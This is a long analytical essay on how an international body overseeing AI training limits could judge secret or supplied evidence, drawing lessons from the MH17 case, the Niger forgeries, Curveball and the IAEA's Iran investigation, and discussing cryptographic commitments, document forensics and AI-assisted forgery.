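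The remaining images still allowed a before-and-after comparison. In its closing speech, the Public Prosecution Service (2021) described a field near Pervomaiskyi where two witnesses had seen a launch. One corner of the field was black on 20 July but not on 16 July, a change the European Space Agency judged consistent with fire. New tracks more than three metres wide led into the field. The missile involved was a Buk, whose launch vehicle is 3.25 metres wide.

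A council could also rely on public evidence in an AI case if the dispute were about whether a large data centre exists or who bought its chips. DePue's analysis of DeepSeek's published weights went further by replacing part of a secret claim about training. If a developer keeps its model private, however, public evidence is unlikely to show what the chips computed.

### The closed briefing of 1993

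The 1993 finding against North Korea grew out of the IAEA's own checks. Its inspectors had been visiting the country since June 1992 and had received much cooperation, but they had also found discrepancies. According to an IAEA account, questions and meetings up to February 1993 cleared up some minor discrepancies but not the major ones. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* reports that the agency's own analysis suggested undeclared plutonium.

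The United States allowed the secretariat to show the Board classified American satellite images of North Korea in a technical briefing, to explain why the secretariat wanted to visit the two sites at Yongbyon. The images only had to show that the request was reasonable, not prove that the buildings held waste. A delegate who suspected the Americans of doctoring the images could still support an inspection that would settle the matter. The briefing was persuasive partly because the agency also had its own plutonium results, which did not depend on American honesty.

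A closed briefing is much weaker when it is the only evidence for a finding. The presenter chooses what to show, and delegates who cannot take the images away cannot have their own analysts examine them. It is also doubtful that the material will stay secret, since delegates normally report to their governments, some of which may be friendly with the accused state. As of 2015, Rauf and Kelley knew of no other time the agency had shown its Board classified American images in this way.

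AI evidence would suit this format less than images of buildings did. Delegates can follow an analyst who points to a structure in a photograph, but few could judge a page of training logs. The logs would also reveal more about their source than a satellite image does. The method would be useless in an agreement between only the United States and China, because the only other council member would be the accused state.

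### The cleared examiner in the MH17 case

In the MH17 case, the United States offered a written statement in place of images. Stolworthy, an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that US intelligence had detected the launch of an SA-11, the Western name for a Buk, as the aircraft dropped out of contact. The launch point was about six kilometres south of Snizhne. The information came from military systems for detecting missile launches, whose workings are secret. Dutch prosecutors accepted the reason for the secrecy and, Wolffenbuttel reports, told the court that an enemy who understands an early warning system can bypass it.

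Dutch law lets one designated prosecutor inspect the secret sources behind a report from the country's own intelligence services. The United States made an exception and gave that prosecutor similar access to its intelligence. American officials briefed him and let him read classified and unclassified documents, though not all the underlying data. He concluded that the sources he had seen supported the American statement.

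A judge asked to rely on this would have had to trust the prosecutor's honesty and technical judgement. The prosecutor had to trust the officials not to withhold contrary information. The defence had the least reason to trust the arrangement, because the examiner belonged to the service that was trying to convict the defendant.

Prosecutors told the court that, in weighing the statement, it should take account of the sources their colleague had not seen. The defence asked to question Stolworthy, and the examining magistrate asked the United States for more information. The Americans replied that the data were top secret and that they could add nothing. In the Public Prosecution Service's *Court session 24 June 2021* (2021), prosecutors accepted that the statement had "limited probative value" and said that they would not use it as evidence.

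The court convicted three of the four accused on 17 November 2022. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the evidence that a Buk had hit the aircraft consisted of photographs of the smoke trail, a witness known as M58, satellite images, intercepted calls, phone-mast data, pictures of the launcher, and missile fragments. The American statement was not on that list. The satellite images of the field dated from 16, 20 and 21 July, as did the ones investigators had bought.

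Wolffenbuttel argued the year before that evidence of this kind should serve only as a lead unless the defence can test it. Wolffenbuttel was once an apprentice at the law firm defending one of the accused, Oleg Pulatov, but the prosecutors reached a similar position. The statement may have had some value as a lead, because it placed the launch in the same area as the other evidence did.

Keeping the images secret also opened the United States to criticism from Russia, whose foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, accused it of "not providing" them. The American broadcaster VOA called this false and quoted the chief investigator, Fred Westerbeke, saying that the team did have the images. That conflicts with the prosecutors' statement that they obtained none. Westerbeke may have meant that one official with security clearance had seen secret material, but outsiders could not tell.

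Before any dispute arose, an AI body's council could appoint several examiners from states with no stake in the outcome. It could also publish exactly what they asked to see and what the supplying state refused. Their report would then be more credible than one from a single prosecutor on one side of a trial. It would still depend on what the supplying state chose to show, and the examiners would need to understand AI training well enough to notice what was missing.

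### Full release, and the ICAO finding

The defence could examine most of the evidence that convinced the Dutch court. Much of it came from or through Ukraine's security service, which had an obvious interest in the result. The court found that prosecutors had acknowledged this origin whenever they used such material, and had verified the material because of it.

Pulatov received the recordings of the most important intercepted calls in February 2020 and more than 900 others that July. According to the prosecutors, the defence had not identified a specific sign of manipulation in any of them by June 2021. The calls also fitted other evidence, as phones the speakers used had moved along the same route as the launcher in the photographs and videos. Pulatov said the speakers had been trying to mislead the enemy about a working launcher. The court found this "totally implausible" because the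 launcher had plainly been there and had fired.

Releasing an item does not help much if nobody explains its provenance, the record of where it came from and who has held it since. In 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a document with nuclear yield calculations to the Associated Press. Hibbs thought it could add nothing to the case against Iran because too little was known about it.

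The MH17 evidence later contributed to a finding against Russia. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case in 2022 before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*. The Council is made up of member states and can decide disputes under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. On 12 May 2025, after written submissions and hearings, it agreed that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", ICAO announced.

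In *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, Pezzano (2026) describes this as the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute. ICAO had not published the reasons for the decision by March 2026, though Russia attached them to its appeal to the International Court of Justice. Russia argues in the appeal, among other things, that the convention does not cover what states do in an armed conflict.

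Russia also objected to the evidence. Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal* quotes Moscow's complaint that the Council made no comprehensive investigation of its own and accepted the conclusions of the Dutch-led technical and criminal investigations. Russia also called some of the evidence fabricated and blamed Ukraine for it, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025). This is the losing side's account, but if it is right about what the Council relied on, much of the Council's evidence came from a case that had already gone through a public trial without the American statement.

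That is a strong basis for a finding, but it came nearly eleven years after the crash. A council dealing with a forbidden training run could not wait for a criminal court to test the evidence.

### Cryptographic commitments

An accused state may allege that its accuser made up the evidence after the dispute began. A cryptographic commitment could answer that allegation without revealing the evidence in advance. The state supplying an image puts it through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint at once and keeps the image secret. If it releases the image later, anyone can repeat the procedure and check that the fingerprints match. A match shows that the image existed when the fingerprint was published, because changing a single pixel would change the fingerprint and, with a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly make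 a second file that matches.

An adversary could identify a short intercepted message by guessing likely sentences and computing the fingerprint of each. The supplying state prevents this by joining a long random number to the message before making the fingerprint. It later releases the message and the number together.

The commitment proves only that a file existed by a certain date. It does not show that a satellite took the picture or that the scene is real, since a forger can also commit to a fake image. A dishonest state could also publish fingerprints of 50 fake images of 50 data centres and later reveal only the one that suited it. To prevent this, the body would have to register every commitment and require the state to reveal, at least to an examiner, all the files relating to the same accusation.

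A blurred copy of an image has a different fingerprint from the sharp original, so fingerprinting alone does not solve Hibbs's problem of degraded photographs. The state could divide the image into 1,024 tiles, fingerprint each one, and combine the fingerprints in pairs until a single one remains. After publishing that last fingerprint, it could prove that a tile belonged to the original by releasing only the tile and ten intermediate fingerprints. This would hide the rest of the scene, but the tile would still show how sharp the satellite's images are. To hide the sharpness, the state could publish fingerprints of the original and a blurred copy on the same day, and let a cleared examiner compare the two images.

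The timing of publication can also reveal information. If a state publishes a fingerprint only when it has found something, each fingerprint alerts its target to a discovery. The state could avoid this by publishing one combined fingerprint every day, including days when it has collected nothing.

Commitments would be most useful in an AI case if the accuser registered its claim before an inspection. It might commit to the dates of a run and the number of chips before inspectors obtained the site's logs. If the figures matched, the council would know that the accuser had not adjusted its claim to fit the logs. Commitments would have helped less in the MH17 case, because the United States was never willing to release the data. A fingerprint from July 2014 would have let the Dutch prosecutor confirm that the files the Americans showed him had existed at the time, but not that he was seeing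 everything.

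## Testing whether a supplied document is genuine

A published fingerprint does not show that a file is genuine. If a state hands over, say, an order for 20,000 AI chips, apparently from a rival's national laboratory, the secretariat still has to work out who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since.

| Kind of document | What happened |
|---|---|
| Genuine | The laboratory ordered 20,000 chips |
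| Forged | The laboratory placed no order, and somebody invented the paper |
| Genuine with additions | The laboratory ordered 2,000 chips, and somebody added a zero |
| Genuine but misleading | The laboratory wrote the order, then cancelled it or left it for a foreign spy to find |

Additions to a genuine document are hard to detect because nearly everything that experts check in it will be true. Some critics suspect that documents on Iran's alleged weapons work contain such additions. A misleading document can pass every test of authenticity, and then only evidence about what happened afterwards can show that it is misleading.

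| Test | What the examiners ask | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Who has held it since it was written? | The first holder may have lied |
| Forensics | Do the paper, ink or file data fit the claimed author and date? | The real author may have written something false |
| Form | Do the letterhead, signatures, names, dates and offices match genuine papers? | The forger may have had genuine papers to copy |
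| Technical content | Do the figures agree, and would the thing work? | The forger may know the subject |
| Hidden facts | Does it contain true details that a forger could not have known? | Somebody with access may have added false ones |
| Independence | Do other sources confirm it without relying on it? | Separate sources can each be wrong |

Examiners usually learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, since one impossible date can discredit a document that looks right in every other way. But real offices make mistakes too, so before treating an error as proof of forgery, examiners need to know whether genuine papers from the same office contain similar errors.

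### Provenance, and what a copy loses

Supplying states resist questions about a document's provenance because the answers could lead to their source. A body can still ask for facts that reveal little, such as when the state acquired the document, whether it came through another government, and whether anyone paid for it.

A request for payment was one reason to doubt the Niger letters, which purported to show that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. An Italian magazine journalist gave copies to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002 and wanted help authenticating them. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated American intelligence on Iraq, reported that the journalist's source had asked for 15,000 euros. The price gave the seller a motive to invent the letters, although people also sell genuine documents, and the letters were not traced back beyond that seller.

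Forensic tests look for traces the writer did not mean to leave. On paper, these include the age of the ink, the pressure of the pen and the dents writing leaves on the sheet below. A computer file may hold its creation date, the name of the user's account or earlier versions of the text. Photocopies lose the physical traces and can hide the edge of a pasted signature. A screenshot or printout loses nearly everything in the file except the visible words.

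Translation also removes evidence. The CIA received an English version of the Niger letters on 7 February 2003. The Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal* (2003) includes the agency's admission that the translators had left out errors of format and grammar, which the agency called "key forensic clues". An AI body should therefore ask for material in its original language and the earliest form the supplying state holds.

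An email can be easier to authenticate than a paper document because many mail servers add a digital signature to each outgoing message. Anyone can check the signature against a public key that the sender's organisation publishes, and the check fails if even one word has been changed. A valid signature is strong evidence that the organisation's server sent exactly that message, unless somebody stole the private signing key. An intelligence service that broke into the server to copy the messages might have been able to take the key too.

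### How the Niger letters failed

In late 2001 and early 2002, before the letters arrived in Rome, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a uranium sale. One contained what it called the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons, according to the WMD Commission's 2005 report on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. When the letters arrived, the CIA's analysts did not ask for them because they thought they already had the text.

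An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau was suspicious within days. One paper in the bundle described a joint military campaign by countries including Iraq and Iran against the major world powers, which the analyst found "completely implausible". The analyst saw that this paper had the same stamp as the uranium agreement, and on 13 January 2003 told colleagues in other agencies that the agreement was probably a hoax. The CIA obtained copies three days later. Its analysts noticed some inconsistencies but did not conclude that the letters were forgeries. On 28 January President Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Africa.

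The IAEA had asked for details on 6 January and received electronic copies of the letters on 4 February. The CIA's covering note said that "the information" could go to the IAEA, and American officials took this as permission to hand over the documents themselves. A summary would have left out the letterheads, stamps and signatures.

Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team, was travelling constantly at the time. He recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American government laboratory PNNL, that the errors were obvious "the day I could sit for a couple of hours". Hersh's *Who Lied to Whom?* (2003) also reported that the team needed only a few hours. A senior IAEA official told Hersh that someone using Google could have spotted the mistakes in one of the letters.

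| What the letters contained | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| A foreign minister's signature on a letter of 10 October 2000 | The minister had left office in 1989 |
| Official paper on the same letter | It came from a military government of the 1980s |
| The signature of Niger's president | It was an obvious fake, "childlike" according to one account |
| A meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000" | That day was a Friday |
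| The legal authority for the sale | The letter cited an out-of-date provision |
| Titles, spelling and stamps | Several were incorrect |

The description of the president's signature and the detail about the old paper come from CNN (2003). CNN's sources said the minister had been out of office for 14 years, but Hersh's date puts the figure at 11, as does The Irish Times' *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war*.

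VOA reported that the IAEA then compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and consulted outside experts. The agency also questioned al-Zahawie, the Iraqi diplomat who had supposedly signed a letter on 6 July 2000, and he denied signing it. An accused state's official would probably deny a genuine letter too, so his denial added little evidence. But the inspectors had also asked who kept the embassy's seal, and al-Zahawie told Time that official Iraqi notes normally carried a seal and no signature. The agency could check that claim against real notes.

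On 3 March the IAEA told the American mission in Vienna that the letters were forgeries, and on 7 March its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they were not authentic. The agency reached its conclusion 27 days after receiving the letters, which the American government had already held for nearly four months.

Baute blamed analysts who shape their work "to please the level above". The Senate committee found that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed "obvious problems" even after the State Department's warning. American officials did tell the IAEA that they could not confirm the reports and had "questions regarding some specific claims". The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) describes this as expressing concern about the documents' veracity. The quoted wording omits that a government analyst had called the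 agreement a probable hoax three weeks earlier. An AI body could require a state that supplies a document to include its own analysts' doubts about it.

Exposing the letters as forgeries did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium in Niger. Tony Blair said that Britain's claim rested on "separate intelligence", which the Carnegie Endowment (2004) linked to an alleged visit by Iraqi officials in 1999. The CIA complained that Britain had not shared this material. In June 2003 the CIA concluded internally that, without the letters, the other reporting was not enough to support the claim. When a document is not genuine, a council should likewise set it aside and judge the claim on the remaining evidence.

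The IAEA exposed the letter easily because the forger had not checked the minister's dates in office. The forger could have looked up the same dates and written a more convincing letter.

### Technical content

An informant's account can pass a content test just as a document can. An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile factories. The Germans passed his reports to the United States but would not let American officials question him, though one met him in 2000 to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent.

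The CIA's weapons analysts believed Curveball largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically accurate. A December 2002 CIA memorandum also claimed that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design, adding "(it works)". The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later investigated this claim and concluded that apparently nobody had produced anything beyond drawings, according to *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006).

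Even a working replica would have shown only that such a factory was possible, because a chemical engineer could have worked out a plausible design without ever seeing one. One CIA manager asked whether some of Curveball's knowledge came from published material. In early 2003, the same manager drafted an email for the CIA's leadership, noting that the parts of Curveball's account that analysts could corroborate were in open literature or concerned places that may not have been restricted.

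Forging an AI training log would call for the same kind of competence. Suppose the forger wants to show a run of 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the 1.1×10¹⁵ operations per second estimated earlier, the run would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 1.1×10¹⁵) ≈ 4.5×10⁶ seconds, or 53 days

At 1.3 kW per chip, the site would draw 26 MW. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token would give about 170 trillion training tokens. A forger who takes these figures from public sources can make them consistent. The forger can also copy realistic details, such as failed chips, restarts and the uneven fall in the model's errors, from developers' published reports on their training runs.

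Checking a log's arithmetic is worthwhile because it catches careless forgers, such as one who counts all of a model's parameters when only some are active. But correct arithmetic is only weak evidence that the log is genuine, particularly when the supplying state has its own AI developers, who know what a real log looks like.

### Details that a forger could not have known

A supplied document is much more credible if it contains a secret detail that is later confirmed. Suppose a log records that a cooling pump failed on 14 March and stopped the run for six hours, and inspectors later find a repair invoice for that pump with that date at the data centre. The match is strong evidence that the log is genuine if the failure was still secret when the state supplied the log, and if that state could not have planted the invoice.

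A match between a document and earlier intelligence can be weak evidence that the document is genuine if the matching fact was not secret, as in the case of the Niger letters. The foreign service's report said that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had planned a visit to Niger in 1999, which agreed with earlier intelligence about a real trip. Officials in Niger knew about the trip, and Italy had copies of cables announcing it. Some IAEA investigators suspected that the trip had given the forger the idea.

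A supplier's account can also clash with the facts. Curveball said that trailers moved in and out of a particular site. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images showed a wall across the trailers' route. CIA analysts set this aside and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. They also took the failure to find the factories elsewhere as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. Once analysts treat contradictions as evidence of deception, no photograph can count against the source. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

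A secretariat can guard against this by writing down, before it checks anything, which results would lead it to reject the document. It should also look for hidden facts in the passages that incriminate the accused state. If a service copied a real log that recorded the pump failure and changed 2,000 chips to 20,000, the repair invoice would still match the log but would not reveal the change.

Baute thought that the key to judging a new piece of information was a "coherent picture" of the country. By 2002 the IAEA's team had spent years in Iraq and could tell whether a defector's story was new or repeated facts from 15 years earlier. A new AI body would have to build such a picture from declarations and routine inspections before it could judge a stolen document reliably.

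### Common origin

Confirmation from a second source adds little if both sources drew on the same document. In November 2002 a French foreign ministry official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. French companies ran Niger's mines, and the French government opposed American policy on Iraq, so its agreement looked valuable. On 4 March 2003 the United States learned that the initial French assessment had rested on the same letters the United States had given the IAEA. French intelligence may have been more sceptical than the ministry. *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that it had warned the CIA that the story was false.

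On 3 February the CIA asked a foreign service that had also reported a Niger deal to confirm that its information had not come from another government. The service, whose name is redacted in the Senate committee's report, answered that the information was "of national origin". The reply gave the CIA no way to test whether this was true.

Curveball's case had the same defect on a larger scale. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from this one informant. The agency's human intelligence service saw itself as a "conduit" and did not try to check whether Curveball was honest. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had mobile factories and attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources".

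Three other informants had each supplied one report that seemed to support the claim. They were separate people, but there were problems with each of them. One, who was connected with an Iraqi exile group, had been exposed as a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew the report and analysts began using it again in July. Another took back the claim in October 2003. The third reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, and the WMD Commission considered this source problematic too.

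On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council about the mobile factories, citing four sources. He had spent days removing doubtful material from the speech, but nobody had told him that one source was a known fabricator or that CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball. The foreign intelligence service's representative had said privately that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment.

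After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers in Iraq. Analysts showed photographs of them to Curveball, who recognised some of the components, and a CIA assessment in May 2003 called the trailers probable weapons plants. This confirmation was circular, because Curveball was vouching for evidence that was supposed to support his own account. The trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Travel records later showed that Curveball had been abroad at the time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004.

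The council members who heard Powell could not have discovered any of this by counting sources. An AI body should ask how many people or documents a set of reports comes from, and whether anyone independent of the supplying state has questioned them. If several governments report the same undeclared training run, the secretariat can compare small details. Two reports that give the same wrong start date, or misspell an engineer's name in the same way, probably share a source. A cleared examiner could also ask each government privately where its report came from, without revealing what the others had said.

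### Forgeries made with AI

The forger of the Niger letters produced about half a dozen documents. With a current AI model, a forger could write thousands of messages between dozens of invented or real employees, give each employee distinct spelling habits, and check all the messages for inconsistent dates. Such a forgery would pass many of the checks that exposed the letters. A secretariat could also use AI to search for contradictions, but the forger would already have had the chance to remove them.

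Using real names makes a forgery harder to dismiss. DFRLab's *How a forged France 24 report fueled a radioactive lie* (2025) examines a fake news site that listed real French journalists as its staff, with their photographs. One of them, Clément Garin, found hundreds of articles published under his name and said he had never written for the site. Looking up the names would have confirmed that the journalists existed, so only asking them exposed the lie. In an AI case, the engineers named in a set of messages would work for the accused state or under its control, so their denials would carry less weight.

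Software that detects AI-written text is of limited use here. It looks for statistical patterns in wording, and a two-line message or a table of numbers has few of them. A positive result would not show forgery either, because engineers at an AI company often use AI to write their genuine messages and code. Some image generators add an invisible watermark, but a forger can choose a generator that does not.

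Content provenance standards help honest people prove where a file came from. The best known, C2PA, lets a camera or program attach a signed record of how it made a file and what edits followed. If somebody alters the file after it is signed, the signature no longer matches. The record shows only which device signed the file and how the file was made and edited, so a photograph of a staged scene can still have a valid signature. Signing can also go wrong, and in September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image made elsewhere.

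These standards would help most with material that the body collects itself, such as inspectors' photographs. Stolen logs and messages would rarely have such records, and a screenshot usually discards them, so a missing record is no sign of forgery. An agreement could require data centres to sign their logs as they write them and send the fingerprints to the secretariat every day. A stolen log that matched a fingerprint already on file would then be authentic beyond reasonable dispute. But a run that the operator had left out of the signed logs would have no fingerprint to match.

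### Which AI material is hardest to fake

Purchase orders for chips are easy to forge but often easy to check, because the manufacturer, shipper, bank and customs office may each have a record of the sale, and the chips have serial numbers. The accused state controls few of these records if it imported the chips, but nearly all of them if it made the chips itself. A genuine order can still mislead if the buyer resold the chips.

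Examiners test internal messages mainly by checking signatures and looking for a second copy. A signed email is strong evidence that somebody sent it. Chat messages usually lack signatures that outsiders can check, so examiners would want copies from both the sender's and the recipient's devices. An authentic message, like an intercepted call, may still be a boast or a joke.

Training logs are plain text that anyone can edit, but they are much harder to fake if they come with checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save at intervals during training. With two successive checkpoints, the training data and the code, experts could repeat the training between them and see whether they ended up close to the second checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Repeating one hour of a run on 20,000 chips would take 1,000 similar chips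 about 20 hours, if the model could be trained at the same efficiency on the smaller cluster. To pass this check at any randomly chosen point, a forger would have to do most of the training.

A finished model is the hardest kind of evidence to fake, because producing a highly capable one takes a great deal of computation. The file could also reveal the type of chip used to train it, as DePue's analysis of DeepSeek's weights did. Comparing its weights with those of public models would probably expose a lightly altered copy. But the file does not show who trained the model or where. A state with large AI developers could train a model itself and claim to have stolen it from a rival's data centre, and the model would pass every test of whether the training had happened.

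## How the IAEA handled the "alleged studies" documents on Iran

The IAEA took 27 days to expose the Niger letters as forgeries. It spent ten years on a much larger set of documents about nuclear weapons work in Iran, and its strongest judgment was that the information was "overall, credible".

The IAEA was already investigating Iran when a single member state told it about the documents in 2005. In 2003 and 2004 the agency had confirmed that Iran had experimented with nuclear material for years without declaring it. Rauf and Kelley's *Nuclear Verification in Iran* traces the Board's 2005 finding of noncompliance to that concealed work, so the finding did not depend on the weapons documents. The agency called them the "alleged studies" documentation and did not name the state that supplied them, though Iran said it was the United States.

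### What the documents described

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), which has a long annex on possible weapons work, is the source of most public information about the documents. They included letters, reports, slides, engineering drawings and videos, and totalled more than a thousand pages. They described work in 2002 and 2003 under the AMAD Plan, a programme that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh ran. Rauf and Kelley say that a significant part of the material was printouts of repetitive calculations.

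Project 5 was meant to make a uranium compound called green salt as a step towards supplying a secret enrichment programme. The enriched uranium would then become metal for a warhead. Other papers described exploding bridgewire detonators, which engineers can fire within about a millionth of a second of each other. An implosion bomb needs that precision because its explosives must squeeze the core evenly from all sides. Project 111's engineers had used computers to test at least 14 successive designs for fitting a spherical payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile.

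Much of the case depended on the link between the uranium and the missile. In May 2008 the agency could not show Iran that link. By November 2011 it had seen further documents that established it. These may well be genuine, since an honest supplier might have searched its files again. But a body should give less weight to a document that fills a known gap than to one in the first delivery, because a forger would know what was missing.

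### Iran's answer in 2008

Iran and the agency first dealt with six older issues under an August 2007 work plan, and by February 2008 the agency considered all of them settled. Over the next three months it showed Iran parts of the alleged-studies material, but the states that had supplied the material did not let the agency give Iran copies of most of it.

Iran replied in May with a 117-page assessment. Iran accepted that some of the people, places and organisations in the documents were real, but said the documents were forged and the data fabricated. It argued that electronic files were easy to invent or manipulate, and dismissed the material on the missile's firing system as "an animation game". In September the agency's Director General told the Board that the matter remained "of serious concern" (ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the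 IAEA Board*).

In comments from that autumn, excerpted on Arms Control Law, Iran argued that any forger would use real names to be convincing. Forgers do use real names, as the fake French news site showed, so the names did little to settle whether the documents were genuine.

The agency also worked out what the new payload could have been, with help from experts whose governments had not supplied the information. They checked six possibilities, including a chemical weapon, a satellite and a nuclear warhead, against features such as the payload's size, its multiple detonators and its ability to explode in the air. They ruled out every non-nuclear payload that might be meant to explode in the air. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that the information, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme.

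This left authenticity as the main question about the missile work. A stolen training log would probably narrow an AI dispute in the same way. If the log showed a run of 10²⁷ operations under a limit of 10²⁴, the accused state would say the log was fake, since it could hardly argue that such a run was within the limit.

### The grounds for "overall, credible"

The IAEA explained why it believed the information in an annex to its November 2011 report on Iran. The annex covered twelve subjects and drew on other information besides the alleged studies documents.

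The IAEA's main argument from the documents themselves was that they were extensive and coherent. The Project 111 reports agreed with one another and with other information about the project, and the letters fitted the daily business of a real programme. The agency thought it "not likely" that anyone had forged material so extensive and complex. This is a good argument against forgery by an amateur, such as the forger of the Niger letters, but a weaker one against forgery by an intelligence service with its own engineers. It also does not rule out a few invented pages among many real ones. The argument would be much weaker in an AI case, now that forgers can use AI to produce such material.

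The agency also questioned the supplying state at several meetings about the state's forensic tests and the sources behind the documents. It was right to ask, but it did not publish the answers, and a supplier's account of its own tests is not independent verification.

More than ten member states had given the agency information that it said tended to corroborate the alleged studies, including procurement details, travel by people allegedly involved, financial records and papers on making explosive parts. Rauf and Kelley dispute the count. They say that most of the weapons information came from two or three countries, and that a total of ten must include countries that reported on the finances and travel of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which sold centrifuge technology. They add that several countries held identical sets of documents, in which case their agreement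 would show only that they had received the same file.

The agency's own research was more independent. It used satellite images and scientific papers, and it interviewed people who had dealt with Iran. One member of the smuggling network said in 2007 that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive. The agency also met a foreign explosives expert who, according to a member state, had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. The agency established in three separate ways that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Iran later confirmed his presence but said he had worked on making tiny diamonds with explosives. These interviews made a weapons programme more plausible, but they did not show that anyone at Project 111 had written the reports the agency held.

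Finally, the agency cited Iran's conduct. Iran's answers had often been imprecise, slow or contradictory, and in late 2003 and early 2004 it had completely cleared a site in Tehran that had housed a defence research centre, saying that it was returning the land to the city. Given Iran's record of hiding nuclear sites, the agency had reason to be suspicious. But governments can be evasive about many kinds of military work, so Iran's evasiveness did not show that the documents were authentic.

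The word "overall" also meant that the agency was judging the information as a whole. The agency did not rate individual documents, so a Board member could not tell which of the thousand pages it trusted most, or whether it had set any aside.

### What the agency concluded in 2015

The investigation made little progress until Iran negotiated a nuclear deal with six powers. On 14 July 2015 Iran and the agency signed a "road-map" to settle the remaining questions by the end of the year. Iran provided written explanations in August, and the agency's experts asked further questions and visited sites in September and October.

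The timetable put pressure on the agency to finish. *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) quotes an Iranian security official who said Iran could not implement the deal until the file on past issues was closed.

The result was the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, dated 2 December 2015. The agency concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device "as a coordinated effort" before the end of 2003, and some afterwards. It found that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible signs of such work after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

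| Subject | 2011 Annex | 2015 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A structured programme until late 2003 | Iran confirmed much of the information on organisations but denied any coordinated weapons programme; the agency found a structure "suitable for" coordinating such work |
| Work after 2003 | Some might still be going on | Some, uncoordinated; no credible sign of any after 2009 |
| Green salt | A source of uranium for secret enrichment | A flawed, low-quality process; no sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared |
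| Detonators | Few non-nuclear uses | Relevant to a bomb, but with growing civilian and conventional military use |
| Large explosives test in 2003 | In "the region of" Marivan | At a location called "Marivan" |
| Computer modelling of a nuclear device | Reported by member states | It took place before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but was incomplete and fragmented |
| Neutron source to start the chain reaction | Reported by member states | One of the indicators was weaker than the agency had thought |
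| Missile payload | Iran refused access to the workshops | Two workshops verified; nothing else new |
| Firing system and test preparations | Supplied information only | No new information |

The clearest check on the alleged studies themselves was of three workshops where, according to the documents, Iran had made parts for Project 111. In autumn 2015 Iran showed the agency videos of all three and let it visit the two that were still operating. The agency verified that these were the workshops described in the documents and that their features and capabilities matched. Whoever wrote the documents therefore knew about real workshops in some detail. But the visits could not show what the workshops had made in 2002, more than a decade earlier. The chips in an AI data centre would probably be replaced more than once in that time.

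The low quality of the green salt process is harder to interpret. A critic could ask why a secret project would use a worse method than the one Iran already had in its declared programme. Either a forger or a small group working apart from the main programme might have got the chemistry wrong.

The evidence for the agency's firmest statement about weapons research, that Iran had modelled a nuclear device on computers, was similarly ambiguous. The agency noticed that some of the wording and parameters in the information it was given matched papers that Iranian researchers had published. The same people may have written both, or a forger may have copied from the published papers. The agency did not publicly explain why it favoured the first possibility.

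### The explosives chamber at Parchin

The sharpest technical dispute was over a claim from other supplied intelligence. Member states had told the agency that in 2000 Iran installed a large steel vessel at the Parchin military complex and put up a building around it. The vessel could supposedly contain the blast of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive, which would allow tests of bomb components without scattering debris. The agency had visited Parchin twice in 2005 but had not chosen this building. In 2011 it said its commercial satellite images were "consistent with" the claim.

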